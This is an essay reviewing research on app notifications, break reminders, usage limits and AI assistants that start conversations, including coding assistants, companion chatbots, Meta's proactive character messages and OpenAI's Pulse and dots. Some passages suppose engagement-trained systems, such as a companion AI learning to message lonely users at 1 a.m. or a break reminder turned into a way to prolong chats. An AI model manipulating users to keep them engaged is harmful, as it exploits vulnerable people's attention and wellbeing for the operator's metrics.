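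People who got their notifications in three batches a day unlocked their phones 37 times on average, against 57 for those with normal notifications. They scored lower on inattention (2.08 against 2.52 on a 5-point scale), felt more in control of their phones and reported less stress, but worried more about missing important notifications (3.62 against 2.74 on a 7-point scale). According to the paper's abstract, batching lowered productivity, and according to one passage in the text, it raised stress, but the table of averages shows the opposite in both cases. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted and changed little else. People who got no notifications also felt less interrupted, but they became more anxious and concentrated no better.

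The table covers 28 outcomes, and the four groups differed significantly on 12 of them. Chance alone would produce one or two. But nine of the 12 had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and Fitz and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. Batching three times a day probably helped in some way, but any single benefit might not appear if the trial were repeated. Almost a third of participants answered too few surveys to be included, although the dropout rate was similar with and without batching.

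Turning alerts off completely has also looked worse in later work. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) describes a preregistered trial, with 205 participants, of disabling notifications for a week. Doing so did not affect how often people checked their phones, how long they used them, or their productivity, distraction or sense of control. People felt that their checking was less habitual, but they were more afraid of missing out. An earlier experiment, *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), had to be shortened from a week without notifications to a single day because so many people refused to take part. According to Fitz and colleagues, its 30 volunteers felt more productive that day, but some became anxious because they could not answer others as quickly as expected.

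If people check their phones just as much without alerts, notifications may affect when people use an app more than how much they use it. Heavy users of a companion chatbot might then gain little by switching off its alerts. But these trials silenced all apps at once, including messages from family and colleagues. Someone who silences only a chatbot has less to miss, so they could feel less anxiety and do less extra checking.

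Comparing users who leave an app's alerts on with users who turn them off can give a misleading picture of the alerts' effects, since people often turn alerts off because they already dislike them. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) draws on Twitter experiments that avoid this problem. In one, Twitter sampled users who had standard push notifications enabled and randomly assigned some to receive none of the notifications its algorithm selected.

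### How an algorithm chooses a reminder

A company can let an algorithm learn which reminder works instead of sending everyone the same one. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* describes how the language-learning app does this with a bandit, a kind of algorithm named after slot machines. A gambler facing a row of machines has to try several to learn which pays best, but wastes coins on the bad ones. For Duolingo, the machines are pre-written reminders, and the reward is a completed lesson.

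Each day the algorithm identifies the reminders a learner is eligible for. A message about a streak, for example, makes sense only for someone who has practised several days in a row. It then selects mostly from the eligible reminders with the best scores, but sometimes selects others. It records whether the learner completed a lesson and updates the scores.

Yan explains in *Push Notifications* that Duolingo scores a reminder by comparing learners who got it with learners who were eligible for it but got a different one. A simple success rate would be a bad score, because people on long streaks tend to practise regardless of which reminder they get. In an invented example, if 60% of learners complete a lesson after the streak message and 58% of equally eligible learners do so after another message, the streak message scores 2 points. A message for beginners that raises completion from 8%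 to 12% scores 4 points, although far fewer people practise after it.

Reminders also lose their effect with repetition, as they did in HeartSteps. Duolingo confirmed this in data on about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Its algorithm therefore lowers the score of a reminder the learner has seen recently:

adjusted score = score − b × 0.5^(n/h)

Here n is the number of days since the learner last got that reminder, b is the full penalty, and h is its half-life. With a half-life of 10 days, half the penalty remains after 10 days and a quarter after 20.

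In Duolingo's online experiments, according to Yan, the bandit increased daily active users by 0.5%, completed lessons by 0.4% and the retention of new users by 2%. The bandit chose only the wording of a daily reminder that learners would have received anyway, and the gains are relative to choosing the wording at random, so they don't measure the effect of sending a reminder. The same method can choose what hour to send a reminder or whether to send one, and the definition of the reward matters more for those decisions.

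### What the reward teaches the algorithm

O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, worked on an algorithm at Twitter that decided whether to send each notification or stay silent. They wrote its goal as the expected value of

y0 + γy1 + γ²y2 + …

where each y is 1 if the user opens that notification and 0 otherwise. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future opens count. If γ is 0, only the current notification matters. The user might open it, however small the chance, and certainly can't open one that never arrives. The best policy is then to send every notification.

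Suppose a user has a 3% chance of opening a dull notification, and receiving it would lower their chance of opening each of the next ten from 10% to 9%. Sending it gains 0.03 expected opens now and loses 0.1 later. An algorithm with γ at 0 will send it, but one with γ above roughly 0.76 will not, because the discounted loss exceeds the gain.

To estimate such future losses, O'Brien and colleagues measured how a person's chance of opening a notification changed after the person had opened or ignored several in a row. In an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions of a product), the resulting system sent fewer notifications than Twitter's existing rules did. Users opened a larger share of the notifications they received, and engagement with the platform stayed the same.

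Other companies have also found that some of their messages had no effect. An algorithm that predicts clicks will send many alerts to people who would have opened the app anyway. Instagram switched to estimating how much each notification would change what the user did, and Meta (2022) reported that it could then send substantially fewer without any decline in engagement. Pinterest randomly assigned users different weekly limits on notifications and used the results to predict who would unsubscribe and how active they would be afterwards. According to Yan, Pinterest cut notification volume by 6–24% while engagement with the site rose by 1–3%. Its most active users got fewer emails, while people who used the site only one to three days a month got more.

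Whether a trial measures clicks or visits can change which notification system looks better. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) reports a week-long test of an algorithm that chose when to send notifications. It increased both visits to the notification page and the share of notifications people clicked. A rival algorithm, based on the badge count (the number shown on an app's icon), also increased engagement but lowered the share clicked.

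A short test can also mislead, especially about the size of an effect. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect seldom changes direction between a short experiment and the long run. At Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of experiments. The size of an effect changes more often. A badge at Pinterest raised daily active users by 7% soon after the experiment began and by 2.5% later.

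One of the exceptions they list concerns notifications. When Facebook filtered out the less relevant ones, people spent less time on Facebook at first, but a year later they were spending more time there than the comparison group. A team that ran the test for two weeks, as many companies do, would probably have concluded that filtering was bad for business. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbots may pose a similar problem, since a company might test a change to the model or its instructions for only a week even though it cares about the effects over the next six months.

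These results suggest that companies and users have some interests in common. People turn alerts off when irrelevant ones annoy them, and an algorithm that accounts for effects far enough into the future can learn to send fewer. But taking a longer view only helps with messages that drive people away. Someone who feels compelled to answer a chatbot every night will keep opening its messages for months, and a system that counts opens will score this as success over any time period. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that users can open a notification without getting any value from it.

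The alternative is to reward what users say they want, perhaps by asking them months later whether they are glad they got the messages. Such answers would come late and from few people, so companies tend to infer what users want from their behaviour. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists a prediction of how likely the user is to want a notification, with how often they have clicked on that type before as one of its main inputs. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes one way this goes wrong. The system gives so much weight to past engagement that someone who likes both stories and short videos, but has lately clicked more on stories, may get alerts only about stories.

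More seriously, an AI companion trained to get replies could learn to message lonely users at 1 a.m. without anyone at the company intending it.

### Prompts that suggest stopping

Field trials have also tested measures meant to reduce use. In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, which they could easily bypass. Kentucky later sued the company, and the state attorney general's office accidentally revealed passages of the complaint that should have been blacked out. According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok's own experiment found that the prompts reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

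A stronger prompt might achieve more than 1.4%. If the complaint's allegations are right, TikTok had reason to keep the one it tested weak. The complaint alleges that an executive approved the feature only if it had minimal impact on TikTok's "core metrics", and that the company planned to revisit the design if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) adds that TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform. TikTok said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes old documents out of context.

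There is little independent evidence on prompts. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) had 16 students use their phones normally for a week, then get notifications about their use, starting when they reached half of a target amount, and then go a week without them. With so few students and no separate control group, it would be hard to tell an effect of the notifications from ordinary week-to-week variation.

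A much larger experiment found that reminders to go to bed increased late-night use. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform, for which 28 celebrities recorded friendly clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made these clips more likely to appear in the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 people, those chosen for the campaign increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

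Luo and colleagues think the recommendation system learned from the campaign. It had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and it had rarely shown them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. When these users watched the reminders, the system began recommending more celebrity videos, and the users stayed longer.

The effect is surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the campaign group had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole increase came from the extra 16.2% of users, each of them added late-night time equal to about 91% of the average user's. People awake at that hour use the app more than average at night, so the increase would be smaller relative to their own habits, but still large for one short clip.

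These reminders were entertaining videos in an endless feed, so the result probably doesn't carry over to a plain pop-up. But it points to a risk for any product that learns from what users do. If users reply warmly to a chatbot's break reminder, and the operator trains the system on those replies, the reminder could become another way to keep the conversation going.

### Friction and limits that bind

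Stronger measures have produced larger reductions. In a three-week experiment with 50 people, phones vibrated gently every five seconds after someone passed their daily limit for an app, and stopped when the person left it. Daily use fell by more than 20%, but rose again when the vibrations ended. This measure is stronger than a reminder but weaker than a lock, because users can keep using the app if they put up with the constant annoyance.

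In a larger randomised experiment, three economists let American smartphone users set daily time limits for their own apps. Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits cut their use of the tempting apps in the study by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, even though nobody paid them to choose strict limits. The economists also paid some people to cut down for a few weeks. These people continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which is consistent with use being partly a habit.

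The economists' model explains why a limit might work where a reminder fails. People find their phones tempting in the moment, using them one day increases use the next, and people don't fully foresee either effect. A reminder arrives when the temptation is strongest and mostly repeats what users already know. A limit lets them decide the day before, when they are calmer, and makes it harder to change their minds.

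The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable. TikTok showed its prompt to teenagers by default, whether or not they wanted to cut down. People who join a study about reducing phone use are more likely to want to cut down. If they choose their own limits, they can make them generous for apps they value and strict for apps they regret using. Built-in screen-time tools offer similar limits, but only a minority of smartphone owners say they use them. Self-set limits may therefore have very little effect across the population, even if they greatly help the people who adopt them.

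Limits imposed by someone else would reach more people, but they would also cut use that people value. Fitz and colleagues suspect that the participants without notifications became anxious partly because the study's app kept them from changing the settings. In an earlier experiment, participants could switch alerts back on at any time, and they became more attentive. A binding limit can also move the activity elsewhere. A teenager locked out of one app can open another, and a study that measures only the first app will miss the switch and count the limit as a success.

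Both problems could be worse with a companion chatbot. A one-hour limit on a video feed makes the viewer miss a few clips, but on a chatbot it might cut off someone in distress halfway through a conversation. That person could also switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. A warning before the limit and a way to finish the exchange would reduce the risk of a harmful interruption, although field evidence on such designs for chatbots is lacking.

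No published trial appears to have measured the effect of break reminders in a chatbot, although ChatGPT has shown them since August 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, and that the company measures success by return visits rather than session length. A reminder could do well on that measure without reducing use. For example, someone who stops after 40 minutes when reminded, then comes back twice that evening, has made more visits and perhaps spent more time in total.

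Another kind of reminder tells users that they are talking to a machine. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a 2026 opinion paper arguing that such notices could increase the distress of people who are already isolated. Although this is an argument and not a trial result, it is a reason to measure distress as well as time spent. A useful trial would randomly assign users to no reminder, a break reminder or a time limit they set themselves, and follow them for several months. It would record their total daily time on all chatbots, their sleep, and whether they were glad to have been interrupted.

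## Experiments with AI systems that start the contact

In most field trials of notifications, people had written the messages in advance. Researchers have studied how people react when an AI writes its own messages by comparing assistants that start the conversation with assistants that wait to be asked. They have often studied programmers, because the assistant can read the work in progress in a code editor and the researchers can score the result.

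### Coding assistants that offer help unasked

In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students in the United States solved Python problems. Each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions unasked. The suggestions appeared beside the code as one-line summaries that the student could expand. Two versions waited until the student had paused for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between rounds. The third left only five seconds between rounds and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three.

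All three versions raised the share of test cases that the students' programs passed, by 12% to 18%. Of the students who tried the basic version, 90% preferred it to ordinary chat. The share was 80% for the version that could also preview its changes in the code, but only 47% for the more frequent version, which some students called "distracting" and "annoying". The more frequent version raised the pass rate about as much as the preview version did, so a company that measured only pass rates would have missed the annoyance.

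The study did not keep the assistants' wording the same, and the ordinary assistant could not see the student's code, while the other three could. Students noticed this, and one preferred the proactive version because it "had more context". The gain could therefore have come from the assistant seeing the code, from it speaking first, or from both. A fairer comparison would offer the same suggestions behind a button, so that students could decide when to look.

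In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers solve three problems, each with a different version of an AI assistant. The first version acted only when asked. The second sent messages and edited the code without being asked. The third did the same, but also showed a cursor where it was working and let users attach a discussion to particular lines. Problems took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions, although 18 people are too few to rule out a modest time saving.

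The programmers spent less time on each response when the assistant was proactive, about 19 seconds compared with 34.5 seconds for the version that waited to be asked. Pu and colleagues suggest that help is easier to understand when it arrives in context. But the wording also differed between versions, and people may ask harder questions than an assistant would answer unprompted. The statistical test also treats 857 exchanges as independent although they came from only 18 people, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

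The disadvantage was disruption, which the programmers rated at 1.56 out of 7 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the proactive version and 3.78 for the proactive version with the cursor. Pu and colleagues conclude that showing the assistant's presence reduced the disruption. That may be right, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

### Welcome and unwelcome moments

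The proactive versions in Pu and colleagues' experiment intervened 398 times. The programmers took up 53% of these interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They responded most often after changing several lines at once (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). They ignored about half of the messages sent just after they finished a block of code. In many of these messages, the AI only acknowledged the code and asked whether they needed more help.

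Disruption was more common while people were writing new code (about 4.7% of exchanges, based on the published counts) than while they were debugging (about 1.5%). A programmer whose code has just failed has already stopped and has a problem to solve, so an offer of help interrupts less.

A small field study found a similar pattern in ordinary work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days. The assistant offered help 229 times, at three kinds of moment. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that came after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history, and 46% of those that followed an unclear request to the AI. When they had just declined an edit by the AI, they engaged with 31% of the offers and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

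Kuo and colleagues did not randomise the timing or keep the wording the same. The assistant offered a review after a commit, but another attempt after a declined edit. The low figure might therefore reflect a poor opinion of the help more than bad timing. An experiment could separate the two by randomly showing the same suggestion either at once or at the next commit.

The studies differ on whether a pause is a good time for an assistant to step in. Pu and colleagues' programmers said that when they stopped typing they were often thinking hard and did not want to be interrupted. Yet the assistant in *Need Help?* offered suggestions after a five-second pause, and most students liked the two calmer versions. One plausible reason is that a badly timed suggestion there disrupted little, since it stayed folded into one line and changed no code until the student asked. In Pu and colleagues' experiment,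 the assistant could start editing the file. If so, how much a message demands of the user may matter as much as its timing.

### Offers of help that hurt

An offer of help can also be unwelcome because of what it implies about a person's competence. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In one story, ChatGPT popped up and offered to work on some ideas. In another, the worker opened ChatGPT and asked for the same help, and ChatGPT agreed. Participants then rated how much the helper made them doubt their competence, which Harari and Amir call self-threat.

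People reported more self-threat when the AI offered help unasked than when they had requested it (2.70 against 2.37), and they were less willing to accept the help (4.91 against 5.43). Both effects were small, at about a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. When the helper was a human colleague, the gap in self-threat was three times as large (2.83 against 1.83). People found an unrequested offer from the AI no more threatening than one from a colleague, but they found asking the AI for help more threatening than asking a colleague.

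A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether asking permission helps. Self-threat was 2.47 when the worker had requested help, 2.93 when the AI offered help and asked "Would you like me to proceed?", and 2.84 when it attached a finished draft without asking. Asking permission evidently did little to make the offer less threatening.

These experiments come closest to changing who speaks first while keeping the words the same. The match is not exact, because in one story the worker makes the proposal and the AI only agrees to it. Harari and Amir caution that their result does not measure the effect of initiative alone.

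Other experiments had similar results. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* reports that, among 135 people, willingness to accept help was lower when they had not requested it. Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) found in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* that unrequested help also reduced people's confidence in their own competence more than requested help did. Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) found in *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* that, among 199 software developers, help started by the agent was threatening only when the agent was more competent than the developer. If this holds generally, better models could make unrequested help both more useful and more threatening.

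Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations, in which people consider what an offer of help implies about them but never receive the help. The students in *Need Help?* did receive it, and most of those who had one of the two calmer versions preferred that version to ordinary chat. Self-threat is probably a drawback of such offers, but useful help may outweigh it.

### Starting the conversation in a feed or a group chat

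People who don't know what to ask for may be glad if the AI starts the conversation. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, randomly assigned 28 people to one of two assistants built into a feed of social media posts. The researchers had filled the feed mostly with two or three topics so that it would seem repetitive. One assistant showed "How can I help you?" and waited. The other commented on the feed, for example that it was 75% food and fashion, and offered a few directions to click on.

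People whose assistant spoke first looked at an average of 7.4 categories of content, compared with 4.1 in the other group. They rated the effort at 2.74 out of 7, while the other group rated it at 4.52. They typed almost nothing and felt just as much in control. Half of the other group had not opened the chat after five minutes. Of those seven people, four later said they hadn't known what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon.

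The two assistants used the same model but different wording, and only one analysed the feed, offered options and gradually mixed in new posts. Any of these differences could explain the broader exploration. The assistant also made its first contact unobtrusively, by displaying an animated button, and gave its analysis only after the user tapped it. In interviews before the experiment, nine of 12 people had preferred an assistant that commented after a few minutes of browsing to one that waited for a request or one that commented constantly.

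Timing is harder in group chats, because the AI has to decide when to speak among people who are talking to each other. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes an agent that continually generates possible remarks. It scores each one from 1 to 5 for qualities such as relevance, urgency and originality, and speaks when the best score passes a threshold. The score rises slightly the longer the agent has been silent. An operator can make the agent more or less talkative by changing the threshold.

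The most impressive result is that people preferred this method in 82% of comparisons. Those people were ten judges who watched pairs of simulated chats between AIs, rather than talking to the agent themselves. The rival method predicted who would speak next and then wrote a remark to suit that speaker's personality, so the two methods differed in what the AIs said as well as when they said it.

In a live test, six pairs of participants chatted on Slack with three versions of the agent for 10 minutes each. Six of the 12 participants preferred the moderately active version, four preferred the one that talked constantly, and two preferred the one that spoke only when it had a strong reason. Seven named this last version as the worst. Participants' ratings of the three versions hardly differed except on social presence and extroversion. All three versions could speak unprompted, and what they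 said varied, so the test can't show whether an agent that starts conversations is better than one that only answers.

In pilot work for the same project, people judging social conversations struggled to notice when the AI spoke and paid more attention to its style and content. If the same is true in other studies of this kind, asking users whether the timing was good may mostly reveal whether they liked the message.

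### Companions and health coaches

Unlike coding assistants, which interrupt to help with a task, companion chatbots can contact users without one, as *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out in an analysis of how such systems work. A user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but turning away a "thinking of you" message may feel like a rebuff. Companion systems can also handle refusals differently. In N.E.K.O, a companion system, declining a game only lengthens the wait before the next invitation. In Miru, a companion app, a refusal affects the agent's assessment of how close it is to the user, and the analysis found no code that would show the user this assessment.

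*ComPeer* (2024) comes closest to testing unprompted companion messages. It describes a peer-support chatbot that learns about users from earlier conversations and messages them first. In a one-week study with 24 people, the chatbot helped users manage stress better over time than one that waited for them to write. Users also felt that it gave them more good advice, and they interacted with it more.

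These results are encouraging but weak. If the groups were equal in size, each had 12 people, and a comparison that small reliably detects only differences of more than a standard deviation. The design also made more interaction almost certain, since an extra message gives users something extra to reply to. The wording of the messages was not fixed, and one chatbot sent messages at times when the other sent none, so the study can't separate the effect of the contact from the effect of the advice.

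Wang and Ouyang (2025), in *Initiative Prompt by Design*, propose that a chatbot that offers new prompts could affect loneliness in two opposing ways. It could reduce loneliness by strengthening the user's emotional attachment, but it could also seem intrusive, which would cancel some of the benefit. They expect the effect of intrusiveness to depend on how much control people believe they have over what happens to them. They write in the abstract that an experiment "is conducted" but give no sample size or results, and the conference classed the paper as emerging research (ERF). It is therefore unclear whether the experiment has been run, and both effects remain hypotheses. The chatbot would offer the prompts after each reply within a conversation, so even a completed experiment would not test messages that arrive hours later.

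Larger trials of companions and health coaches have compared other things:

- **Use against no use.** *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend at least 10 minutes a day with a companion chatbot or on word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, though its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The trial did not vary who wrote first.
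- **A language model against simpler software.** *Bloom* (2025) tested an exercise app with an AI coach and push notifications against a version without the language model, in 54 people over four weeks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the coach increased use of the app about fivefold, while physical activity stayed comparable. The words differed, and the experiment did not isolate the notifications.
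- **Different words with similar reminders.** *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial in which 81 people got nutrition advice from a template, from a language model that rephrased the template, or from one that also counselled them. The researchers used afternoon reminders and evening nudges to keep people taking part, and did not test the effect of sending them.

Pooling trials hasn't settled the effect on loneliness either. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials with 190 people in total. The average effect was a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. There were too few trials to compare kinds of agent, let alone agents that write first with agents that wait. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital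 twins in tackling loneliness* covers a 12-week study in which loneliness fell among older adults who had an enhanced routine with a voice assistant. But both groups had two sessions a day, so the study compared the content of the routines.

No published randomised trial appears to isolate the effect of unprompted messages from a companion chatbot or a personal agent, although Meta has reportedly trained chatbots to send them. Automated benchmarks don't replace such a trial. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), for example, uses a language model in place of the user, so it can't measure effects on people such as loneliness or lost sleep. To separate the effect of being contacted from the effect of what the message says, a trial would also need the group described earlier that gets only a bland "Hello".

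### Weighing the benefits against the costs

The case for unprompted contact is strongest for warnings, because people can't ask about a danger they haven't noticed. One developer in Kuo and colleagues' study had been following an official guide and missed a possible error that the assistant caught. Harari and Amir cite a principle from Horvitz (1999) that a system's initiative should depend on its confidence, the user's goals and the cost of errors. In simple form, let p be the chance that a warning is right, B the loss it would prevent and C the cost of a needless interruption. Sending the warning is worthwhile if

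p × B > (1 − p) × C

If a bug would waste an hour and a false alarm wastes a minute, the assistant should speak whenever the probability of a bug is above 1/61, or about 1.6%. But at that threshold the user would get 60 false alarms for every real one and would soon stop reading them. The rule works only if it also counts the damage each false alarm does to later warnings. It is also hard to apply to an AI companion that writes to say hello, because there is no error to prevent and the benefit depends on whether the person wants company.

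Unprompted contact can also spare users effort. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of people who open one very large chatbot product leave without typing anything. Some may have opened it by accident, but others may have been stuck, like the participants in Xie and Qi's study who "didn't know what to say". However, users who are spared effort may understand less of their work. Nine of Pu and colleagues' 18 programmers came to rely on the AI to some extent and moved towards reviewing its work, and several participants worried that they no longer understood their own code. This evidence comes from observation and interviews, and none of these experiments tested whether people could still do the work without the assistant.

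The most appealing argument for unprompted messages is that they help people who would never ask for support, but it is also the least tested. Someone who is depressed or ashamed may find it hard to write first, and ComPeer's results are compatible with a benefit for such people. But volunteers for a chatbot study have already agreed to talk to a chatbot, so these trials probably miss many people who would never ask for support, and may also miss those who would find the messages most intrusive.

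Most of the measured benefits also went to people who already had the program open. A suggestion beside someone's code or a few options in a feed can save effort, but neither reaches people who have put their phones away. These findings therefore provide little evidence that push notifications from a companion chatbot help users. ComPeer's one-week study is still the closest evidence on that question.

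Letting users arrange the contact beforehand might keep some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. Some students in *Need Help?* wanted to choose when the assistant was proactive, and Harari and Amir suggest letting people set different levels of initiative for different tasks. If someone asks a companion on Sunday to check in on weekday evenings, the messages may not feel like a judgement or an intrusion. They could still become unwelcome by Thursday, so an easy way to cancel them would matter as much as the original choice.

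## What deployed chatbots do, and what happens to people who use them heavily

Companies have released chatbots that message users first, but they have not published trials of how these messages affect people. Meta's version is the best documented, because Business Insider saw internal guidelines for it in July 2025. The guidelines came from Alignerr, a data-labelling company, and described a training project named Omni. The project's chatbots were characters made in AI Studio, which Meta launched to let anyone create an AI character and chat with it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web (Meta, 2024).

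### Meta's rules for writing first

A Meta chatbot character could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. It could send one follow-up and had to stop if the person didn't reply. Engadget reported that, according to a Meta spokesperson, the user must have started the original conversation and the chatbot would stop messaging if the user ignored it.

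In one sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has found any new soundtracks or composers, then offers suggestions for the next movie night. The message refers to an old interest of the user's and gives them two easy ways to answer. Freelance workers used an internal Meta tool to check that such messages were relevant, friendly and within the rules. They judged relevance and tone from the wording, while a count of past messages determined who could receive a follow-up.

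These limits most help people who ignore unwanted messages, since they get one follow-up and no more. They help less if someone feels obliged to answer, because the character stops only when the person doesn't reply. If Meta counts replies to follow-ups towards the five messages, each reply could also help keep that person eligible for another. It is unclear from press accounts of the rules whether a character can write first again after a reply, and whether each character has its own limit. If each does, someone who chats with six characters could get six follow-ups.

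Characters also had to avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had mentioned them first. If a user had told a character about a divorce, for example, the character could bring it up again. The exception therefore covers some of the people an unprompted message might affect most.

According to the guidelines, the project would "provide value for users" as well as bring them back. Press reports also pointed to Meta's forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that most of that money was to come from companies that use Meta's Llama models, which makes the forecast weaker evidence of a financial motive for bringing users back. But Meta had said it might add advertising to its chatbots, which would make returning users more valuable.

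Meta declined to tell Business Insider which of the features were already public. On August 10, 2026, it stopped letting people create or edit AI Studio characters, to concentrate on products built on its newer Muse Spark model. Meta is keeping existing characters and chats active, so the change may not have ended the follow-ups. But people who made a character can no longer rewrite it if they dislike how it contacts others. Teenagers can chat with Meta's own assistant but not with AI Studio characters, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

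The five-message rule creates a cutoff like the one in the Chinese study of push alerts, so Meta could measure the effect of its follow-ups by comparing people who sent four messages with people who sent five. But with such small counts, one more message is itself a sign of greater interest, so Meta would have to check that later use rises more between four and five messages than between three and four or between five and six. Comparing everyone who got a follow-up with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because those who got one already chatted more.

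### From Pulse to Dots

OpenAI began with Pulse, a daily digest released in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) said that it let ChatGPT "start the conversation". Each night, ChatGPT did research based on the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and in the morning it showed the results as a set of cards. Users could connect Gmail and Google Calendar, but both connections were off by default.

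OpenAI described Pulse as "meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling", and parts of the design support this. The cards ended with a message that said "That's all for today", whereas a social media feed has no end. But the same message listed topics for the next day and asked what else the user would like to see. Each card also disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question. These choices probably shortened each visit while giving people a reason to come back every morning, an effect that measuring session length alone would miss.

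Users could turn Pulse off, although the setting was called "Reference memories in Suggestions". Another setting, "Show Pulse in new chats", only removed it from the main window. In mid-2026, when Pulse was still limited to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, OpenAI announced that it was retiring the feature. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the company had learned that proactive features are most useful when users can steer them. It told people who liked the digest to schedule a daily briefing instead. Many student testers had earlier found Pulse useful only after they began telling it what they wanted.

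A scheduled task lets the user choose the subject and the time. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have also been able to create tasks that start when something happens in another app, such as a new Gmail message arriving, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. The user still sets up the task, but its timing can now depend on when somebody else sends an email. Free users can't create tasks of this kind, and can have only three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day, so they get no more than three results a day. That limit probably has more to do with computing costs than with interruptions, but it reduces interruptions too.

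Dots, which OpenAI released on September 29, 2026, do much more without being asked. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and said they would "find ways to help before you ask". In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

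*OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. This research is read-only, so a dot can look for things worth mentioning but can't change anything. In *Dots opens up* (2026), Ortiz, a technology reporter and self-described sceptic about agents, describes setting up a dot on a whim and giving it no further instructions. It began sending notifications about things it had noticed, and Ortiz was "honestly amazed" by them. One reporter's reaction is little evidence of how the average user would respond, but it shows that a dot can start contacting users before they have asked for anything in particular.

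Users can pause a dot at any time and choose what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A new activity view lets them stop or redirect its work. On personal plans, dots are available only to people aged 18 and older. Since November 18, 2026, dots have also been available in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces unless the administrator opts out.

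OpenAI also offers custom rules and runs a separate check before a dot acts (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Asking for approval works well for actions such as purchases, because the dot can wait until the user agrees, but it works badly for notifications, because the request itself interrupts the user. A user who wants quiet evenings has to say so beforehand or pause the dot.

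The TV example fits the case for unprompted warnings, and the exchange ends once the user gets the refund or doesn't. The movie character's question about soundtracks has no such endpoint, and for the operator it succeeds if the user starts talking. Both AI-initiated messages might arrive as identical-looking alerts, but the number of users who respond would be a much better measure of the first message's value than of the second's.

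### Breaks, quiet hours and companion apps

OpenAI has also added features that interrupt or prevent use. When it introduced break reminders in August 2025, it said its goal "isn't to hold your attention", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). It also announced changes to how ChatGPT responds. The company was working to help ChatGPT detect signs of emotional distress, and planned to have it help people think through personal decisions, such as whether to end a relationship, without simply giving an answer.

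Announcing these changes together was reasonable, but it makes the reminders harder to evaluate. If people used ChatGPT less at night after August 2025, the cause might be the reminders, the new answers or the start of the school year.

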